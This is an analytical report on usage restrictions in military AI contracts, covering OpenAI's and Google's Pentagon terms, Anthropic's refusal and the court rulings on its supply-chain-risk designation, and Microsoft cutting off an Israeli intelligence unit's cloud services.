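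After employees and users protested, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement. The first bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", and the second extends the ban to the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Tillipman doubts the first sentence because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the Pentagon only has to follow its own interpretation of the law.

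The second sentence weakens that objection. Buying the data is generally lawful, so the sentence would be meaningless if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance. The sentence also records how the Pentagon understands the limit, which would help OpenAI in a dispute. This makes the clause the strongest one published. OpenAI got it only because outsiders could read and criticize the original wording.

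Tillipman's other objection still stands. Both sentences cover only deliberate conduct ("intentionally" in one, "deliberate" in the other), and the published text does not define domestic surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign group's contacts and it produced detailed files on Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it never set out to monitor them. The amendment also does not protect foreigners abroad.

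OpenAI reports that the Pentagon also "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That restriction would go beyond existing law, but OpenAI doesn't quote a clause that contains it.

### Technical limits and the right to walk away

OpenAI relies heavily on its own limits outside the quoted clauses. Its models run only in the cloud, its software checks requests, and OpenAI staff with security clearances oversee the work. Tillipman thinks these limits may be the most meaningful protection available, because software can block a use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years.

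OpenAI argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model running on the device. This argument works well for a drone that must keep flying when the enemy jams its signals. It is weaker for a missile launcher with a reliable connection, because a model in a distant data center could pick the targets and send them to the launcher.

The technical limits also conflict with the Pentagon's stated aims. Hegseth's January memo called for models free from usage policy constraints on lawful military work. If OpenAI's filters block a lawful request, it is unclear from the published clauses whether the filter or the "all lawful purposes" clause takes priority. Altman told employees that OpenAI hoped its models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the filters depend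 partly on the Pentagon's goodwill.

OpenAI also points out that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But it would first have to learn of the violation, and by then the harm might be done. Ending the contract would also take the model away from legitimate users, so a company is unlikely to do it over a single disputed operation.

### What Google, xAI and others agreed to

xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that the company agreed to the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. No limits of xAI's own have become public, so as far as outsiders know, only the law restricts the military's use of Grok.

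Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a report by The Information summarized in Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). In further wording reported by The Jerusalem Post, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, including picking their targets, without "appropriate" human oversight and control.

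On its face, this goes further than OpenAI's weapons clause, because it doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the reported wording doesn't define "appropriate". The grammar also leaves open whether mass surveillance would be acceptable with enough human oversight.

Another reported clause denies Google any right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google therefore has its own written limit but has given up the obvious means of enforcing it. Reuters could not verify the report, but the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* says a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language.

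Close to 600 Google employees signed the April letter opposing classified work, according to Fortune (2026). They warned that unless Google refused such work, harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. This is a stronger objection than a complaint about wording, since even a perfectly worded clause is of little use to a vendor that can't see how customers use its product.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, according to DW: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Oracle joined them and that the announcement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumed that the others had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but the contracts are not public. Emirates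 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Without the wording, outsiders cannot tell whether that requirement adds anything to Pentagon policy.

### What the records add about OpenAI's deal

The Intercept obtained records that include an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27, 2026. OpenAI had presented its engineers as a safeguard, but the readable text of the contract covers only their job of helping government staff set up and use the system, though they might do both. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region.

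The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely, so it may contain strong limits or almost none. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but he didn't mention the condition in the published clause. His statement could be accurate if the redacted section goes further than that clause, but outsiders can't check. The documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements, which may include one.

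A dispute over another document shows how hard it is to identify the final text. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in contract version P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with that number. OpenAI replied that the version Biddle found was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract omits it.

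The evidence is mixed on whether the released version was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed version could disprove it. The Intercept also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The records show that someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

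Anyone requesting such records should ask for the signed agreement, every modification and every document the agreement incorporates. Modifications usually carry serial numbers, so a gap in the numbering suggests that one is missing. Asking the agency to confirm in writing which version is in force also helps.

### A checklist for reading a military AI contract

1. Parties: which company signed with the military, and do the AI developer's limits also bind every reseller and contractor?
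2. Priority: if the contract conflicts with the public usage policy, which one applies?
3. Permitted use: is there an any lawful use clause, and which prohibitions, if any, override it?
4. Conditions: does a prohibition apply only "where required by law" or "as permitted by" some policy? If so, it probably adds nothing to that law or policy.
5. Verbs: does the military promise that it "shall not" do something, or do the parties merely agree that it "should not"?
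6. Intent: does the clause cover foreseeable side effects, or only deliberate acts?
7. Definitions: does the contract define terms such as "domestic surveillance", "autonomous weapon" and "human oversight"?
8. Date: does the contract expressly keep today's standard if the law or policy later becomes looser?
9. Filters: who runs the safety software, who can order changes to it, and what happens when it blocks a lawful request?
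10. Monitoring: can the vendor see how troops use the model on classified networks? Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether its tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, The Intercept reports.
11. Disputes: can the vendor suspend a contested use at once, or must it keep supplying the model while the argument continues?
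12. Changes: who can amend the terms, and does anyone have to tell the public?

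## When a company refuses to revise: Anthropic and the Pentagon

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in February 2026, and Google reportedly did so in April. Anthropic refused because it would have had to give up two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude. The day after Anthropic made its refusal public, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

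Anthropic sued in two courts, so outsiders know far more about this dispute than about the deals its competitors signed. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026). Most of the facts in it are undisputed.

### Anthropic loosened its limits first

Anthropic's usage policy for ordinary customers is stricter than the one it wrote for the military. In June 2024, the company announced its first exceptions, which allowed selected government agencies to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence within the law. At that point, it still banned those agencies from using Claude for weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

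The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a separate policy that permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. This policy loosened Anthropic's restrictions only for the military.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. Pentagon officials told the company to remove every remaining restriction and accept a term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its Pentagon policy throughout.

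Anthropic's two remaining bans are narrower than the ones it had in 2024. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare still lets the military use Claude to plan a strike that a person orders. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans doesn't protect foreigners, or an American whom an agency singles out. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions over two years and then defended the rest.

The two remaining restrictions also had no technical backing. The commercial version of Claude runs with software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, runs with a monitor that records risk scores but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin called the Pentagon usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technically and had no direct view of how the military used the model.

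### From negotiation to blacklist

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Lin found the private talks consistently respectful, but the public argument was sharper. Hegseth's January memo had required AI contracts to include language allowing any lawful use, and news reports quoted him as saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February.

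Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security that can bar it from defense work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

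On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity.

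Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two separate laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating, and on the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

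### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. If Anthropic's terms forbid something the law allows, an unelected company has narrowed the options of a commander who answers to the public. Amodei accepted much of this, writing on February 26 that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

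The argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment because a general-purpose model may be part of many systems at once. An officer defending a base would need to know whether a request counts as lethal autonomous warfare under a vendor's definition, and might have only seconds to find out. Michael said that in the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, because no military could rely on phoning a supplier during an attack.

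Joel Thayer made the case most clearly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

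The Pentagon also argued that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked it to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. The evidence is thin, since the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Anthropic also took no step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

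Part of the risk assessment also turned out to be wrong. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next declaration a week later. The government then relied on a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future version of Claude.

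These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else, and nobody in the case disputed that it could. They are weaker reasons for declaring the company a danger. The best argument for going that far is that contractors build Claude into their own products, so Claude could remain in the Pentagon's systems even after the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts. But Michael did not give that reason in the memo on which the designation was based.

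### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a practical reason for each restriction. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

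This claim is narrower than a moral objection to autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could have tested it. It also implies that the limit should end when the models improve, but it is hard to say who should decide when they have. The Pentagon has its own testers and, under Directive 3000.09, its own review of autonomous weapons. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the model, but it also has a reputation to protect and could remain cautious for longer than the evidence justified.

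Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A model can sort millions of purchased location records into files on individuals, which once took a large staff. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. The company was declining to sell its own product for this work, which the government could still do with another company's model. That left closing gaps in surveillance law to Congress, where a critic could fairly say the job belongs.

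Both restrictions barred lawful conduct, so an "all lawful uses" term would have removed them completely. Most of OpenAI's published limits only repeated existing law or policy, which helps explain why the Pentagon could accept them but not Anthropic's.

### Two laws, two courts

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, and Hegseth used both. Each law defines supply chain risk differently and has its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

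| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense act passed after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
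| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was retaliation for speech the cause? | Yes | No |

The first two differences in wording explain much of the split. A company that openly argues over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary planning subversion, but easier to describe as a person who might manipulate a product, depending on what "manipulate" means.

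### Judge Lin's ruling in August

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She wrote that Congress aimed that law at covert acts such as hidden code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had conceded, she noted, that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted because it asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that were enough, the Pentagon could apply the label to any supplier it found difficult.

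She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to determine that less intrusive measures would not work and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters to the committees contained only a standard sentence saying that no such measures were available. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

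On free speech, Lin had to decide whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. The government argued that it would have. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. She also relied on the posts of February 27, in which Trump called the company "RADICAL LEFT" and Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance and one of the July 2025 AI awards. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

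The finding of retaliation is well supported for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, because no security risk in Pentagon systems could explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. It is less certain for the designation. On February 24 Hegseth had threatened to make the designation if Anthropic did not accept the contract term, which suggests that the refusal mattered at least as much as the publicity. Lin answered that the threat came only after the dispute had reached the press. She also noted that the government later argued Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed, in which case signing the term would not have removed the risk.

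Lin thought that the Pentagon's other conduct contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. One day after the designation, Michael wrote that a deal was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. It is hard to see why anyone who feared sabotage by Anthropic would want to force the company to supply more, although the Defense Production Act point is the weakest of these, since a product can be essential even if its maker is unreliable.

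Finally, Lin held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the designation under section 3252, but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September

The judges in Washington had signaled early that they would defer more to the Pentagon. On April 8 they refused to suspend the other designation during the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.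 Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon would soon need a newer model, so the safety of the current one did little to resolve the dispute, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in No. 26-1049, and Rao joined it. They read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense of skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

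This also let the majority avoid the fact that had helped Anthropic most in California, which was that the company cannot access a deployed model. Anthropic still decides how to train the next one, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Lin had already considered future models and found that the concern was not urgent, because the Pentagon tests each version and controls when to deploy it. The majority has a point that testing may miss a subtle change, especially in software that nobody fully understands. But the same is true of every AI company that sells to the Pentagon, and Anthropic differed in having restrictions it meant to enforce.

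The judges disagreed on the other issues too:

- **Alternatives.** Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and need not examine every contractor's use of Claude. Lin had found no sign that Hegseth considered anything milder.
- **Notice.** Katsas held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth turned down the appeal on June 3. Lin refused to assume that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.
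- **Speech.** Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, and not for the company's views on regulating AI.

The two rulings conflict mainly over why Hegseth acted, since he signed both designations on the same day for the same reasons. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has the narrower definition. The courts also reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin reviewed a designation along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The order and the ban, both sweeping, are the strongest evidence of a wish to punish.

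### What the dissent argued

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, would have ruled for Anthropic. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" must refer to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

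On the text alone, the question is close. The list also includes "extract data", which does not require malice, and Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Both choices favor the majority. Henderson's argument about the consequences is harder to answer. If enforcing a use restriction counts as manipulating the product, any vendor willing to enforce one fits the definition. As she put it, the company that replaces Anthropic must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

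The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, is useful for its dates and list of filings, but it misstates Henderson's position. It says she argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk, when she argued that it did not. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives her position correctly, with page numbers from the opinion. CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so its view that the majority set "a troubling precedent" is not neutral.

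### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which most of the court's active judges would have to approve. The company argues that the panel majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier decisions.

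In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports the request, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements show which threats it had in mind. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have also urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

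The judges had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The prediction is plausible but uncertain, because three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare. If the judges refuse, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The designation under the 2018 law stands until either court rules otherwise.

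### What refusing cost Anthropic

Federal agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended access to Claude on February 27, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed in the next few days. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

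Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing when it made this forecast, and most of the loss has not happened. Lin suspended the measures in her case on March 26, less than a month after they began. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since then. Lin answered that growth during the suspension was little evidence of what would have happened without it. That is fair, but the growth does show that the damage was reversible.

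The remaining consequence for Anthropic is exclusion from defense work, because the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and the products that contractors supply for them. The effect may spread to civilian work, since a contractor with both military and civilian customers may find it simpler to use one AI model for both. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

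Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. A company with little income outside defense could not have drawn on much of this support, and might not have survived until a court ruled.

### What the refusal protected

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but they cover only the use of Claude. The Pentagon can use other companies' models, whose terms allow any lawful use or are less restrictive than Anthropic's, so the refusal did not stop the military from using AI for autonomous weapons or for analyzing Americans' data. The public also learned what the Pentagon was asking vendors to accept, which may have had a larger effect than Anthropic's refusal to supply Claude for those uses. OpenAI added its limit on commercially bought data on March 2, after a weekend of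 protest from users and employees.

Anthropic also could not have known whether the military respected either limit after the break. Hegseth ordered the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and during that time it had no more ability to see how troops used Claude than before.

A vendor might try to fix this with technical controls, such as filters that block forbidden requests, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that riskier. Katsas treated Anthropic as a risk because it could shape how future versions of Claude behave, even though the company's limits existed only on paper. A filter that refuses a lawful military request would fit the majority's definition of "deny" even more easily. OpenAI's filters are probably safe as long as the Pentagon agrees to them. If the Pentagon withdrew its agreement, the government could use the legal argument that worked against Anthropic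 against OpenAI too.

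## Restrictions that were kept or enforced

Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits made news because the Pentagon punished the company for it. Most restrictions that hold get no coverage, because a company that leaves a ban in place gives reporters no event to write about. Projects that track changes to web pages miss these restrictions for the same reason. These sources therefore include most of the famous reversals but very few of the promises that lasted.

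A count of weakened restrictions doesn't show how often restrictions hold unless the total is also known. Five weakened restrictions would mean that such promises are nearly worthless if there were only six, but that they usually hold if there were sixty. A fairer method is to list the restrictions in force on a chosen date, then find out what happened to each one and how long it lasted. Google's ban on weapons work, which followed its withdrawal from Project Maven, stayed in place for more than six years before the company deleted it.

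An unchanged policy page doesn't prove that an organization kept its promise. The organization or its customers may be breaking the rule in private, or nobody may ever have wanted to break it. A restriction is tested only when someone with money or authority wants the organization to break it and refusing would hurt the organization. Of the four cases below, only Microsoft's clearly passed such a test, and only after failing it for a long time.

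| Restriction | Text in 2026 | Conduct | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | In force | A military customer apparently broke it for years; Microsoft then cut off some services | Yes |
| US policy of human control over nuclear weapons use | Presidential ban gone, weaker statute remains | No known breach, but the systems are secret | Not publicly |
| 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons | Still published | Disputable for some AI companies | Only for a few signatories |
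| 2022 letter against arming general-purpose robots | Still published | Hard to check from outside | No clear test |

### How Microsoft came to cut off an Israeli military unit

Microsoft sells software, Azure cloud storage, and AI tools such as translation to Israel's defense ministry. During the war in Gaza, employees protested that the military might be using these products to harm civilians. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) responded that its own staff and an outside firm had investigated, interviewed dozens of employees, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The company also acknowledged that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers.

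On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. According to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit had concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold a whole population's calls. The Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Dutch servers, according to leaked documents, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

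Nine days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

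Microsoft did this without opening any customer files, because it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These could show how much storage the ministry bought, but not what it kept there. Smith credited the Guardian with sources whose information Microsoft could not obtain itself. Microsoft therefore relied on outside evidence and acted on an incomplete picture. Smith did not explicitly say in his message that the unit broke the rules, but the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials so in private.

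Microsoft enforced a ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith wrote that the company had applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. Microsoft's May 2025 summary of its terms mentioned a ban on inflicting harm but not one on surveillance, and the company first cited the surveillance rule in its August update. This does not prove that it changed its terms over the summer, but archived copies would show whether it did.

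### What the cut-off achieved and what it cost

The decision covered specified services for one unit, and the ministry kept its other Microsoft software, cloud services and AI tools. Microsoft also continued to help Israel with cybersecurity. Hossam Nasr, an organizer of the employee protests, called the move a "significant and unprecedented win" in an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek, but said most of the contract remained intact. Amnesty International welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to examine all its sales of surveillance and AI equipment to Israel, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

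The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance. Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no capability. They had a motive to say so, but the claim is plausible, because sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. As with Anthropic's refusal, the restriction applied to only one company's product, so the customer could go elsewhere.

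Microsoft lost Israeli defense business, partly because of the cut-off. By May 2026 Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, and the defense ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. Another reason was that Microsoft had lost Israel's main government cloud tender to the same two rivals in 2021. When the company appointed a new head of its Israeli business in August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described its local image as at a low.

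Microsoft also had practical reasons to enforce the rule. Protesters had disrupted its developer conference and entered Smith's office, and the company feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where the data was stored. The case is therefore weaker evidence of principle than a refusal with nothing to gain, but it is good evidence that a restriction can hold when some of the pressure favors keeping it.

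Globes also reports a belief that Amazon's and Google's agreements with Israel make it hard for them to cancel on their own. If so, the ministry has shifted its business to vendors less free to do what Microsoft did. Berger had warned that security agencies may avoid private suppliers that can cut them off. He also asked where a company should stop. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance program itself and not just to hosting it, the same objection might apply to the unit's copies of Word and Excel.

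Microsoft enforced its surveillance rule against Israel, but an American vendor would find it harder to enforce such a rule against the Pentagon, because President Trump's June 2026 memorandum aims to take that power away from companies. Microsoft has a classified-network agreement with the Pentagon, but the contract is not public, so outsiders do not know whether the same rule binds the Pentagon.

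### Microsoft's changes after the case

By June 2026 Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised to examine national security deals more closely before signing them, tighten oversight of employees' security clearances in some foreign markets, and review its policies periodically as conflicts develop. It also promised employees better guidance and a channel for raising concerns, anonymously if they wish.

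The security clearance step addresses a weakness that the terms of service could not fix. According to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there. People familiar with the investigation said it examined their conflicting loyalties. Microsoft also looked into whether its Israeli managers had told headquarters how the ministry was using its systems. The head of the Israeli business and several managers left, but Microsoft's summary does not mention their departures.

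The first of the five steps could matter most, because a vendor has far more leverage before a military moves its data than afterward. But all five are internal, and none lets an outsider check a particular contract. In December 2025 shareholders had voted down a proposal that would have made Microsoft assess whether its human rights checks work. The next violation may therefore also come to light only through a leak.

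### Human control of nuclear weapons

At the end of 2024, at least two official texts committed the US to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons use. One was the ban in President Biden's October 2024 framework, which President Trump revoked in June 2026 without publicly replacing it. The other, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, survived because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

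The surviving text is weaker. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states as US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress attached no penalty or reporting requirement, and it used "should not" rather than "shall not".

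The section also protects less of the process than an earlier proposal would have. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues filed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Biden's framework had used the same broad idea. The enacted section refers only to execution. A president could therefore order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system without violating the principle in section 1638, as long as people carried out every step of the order.

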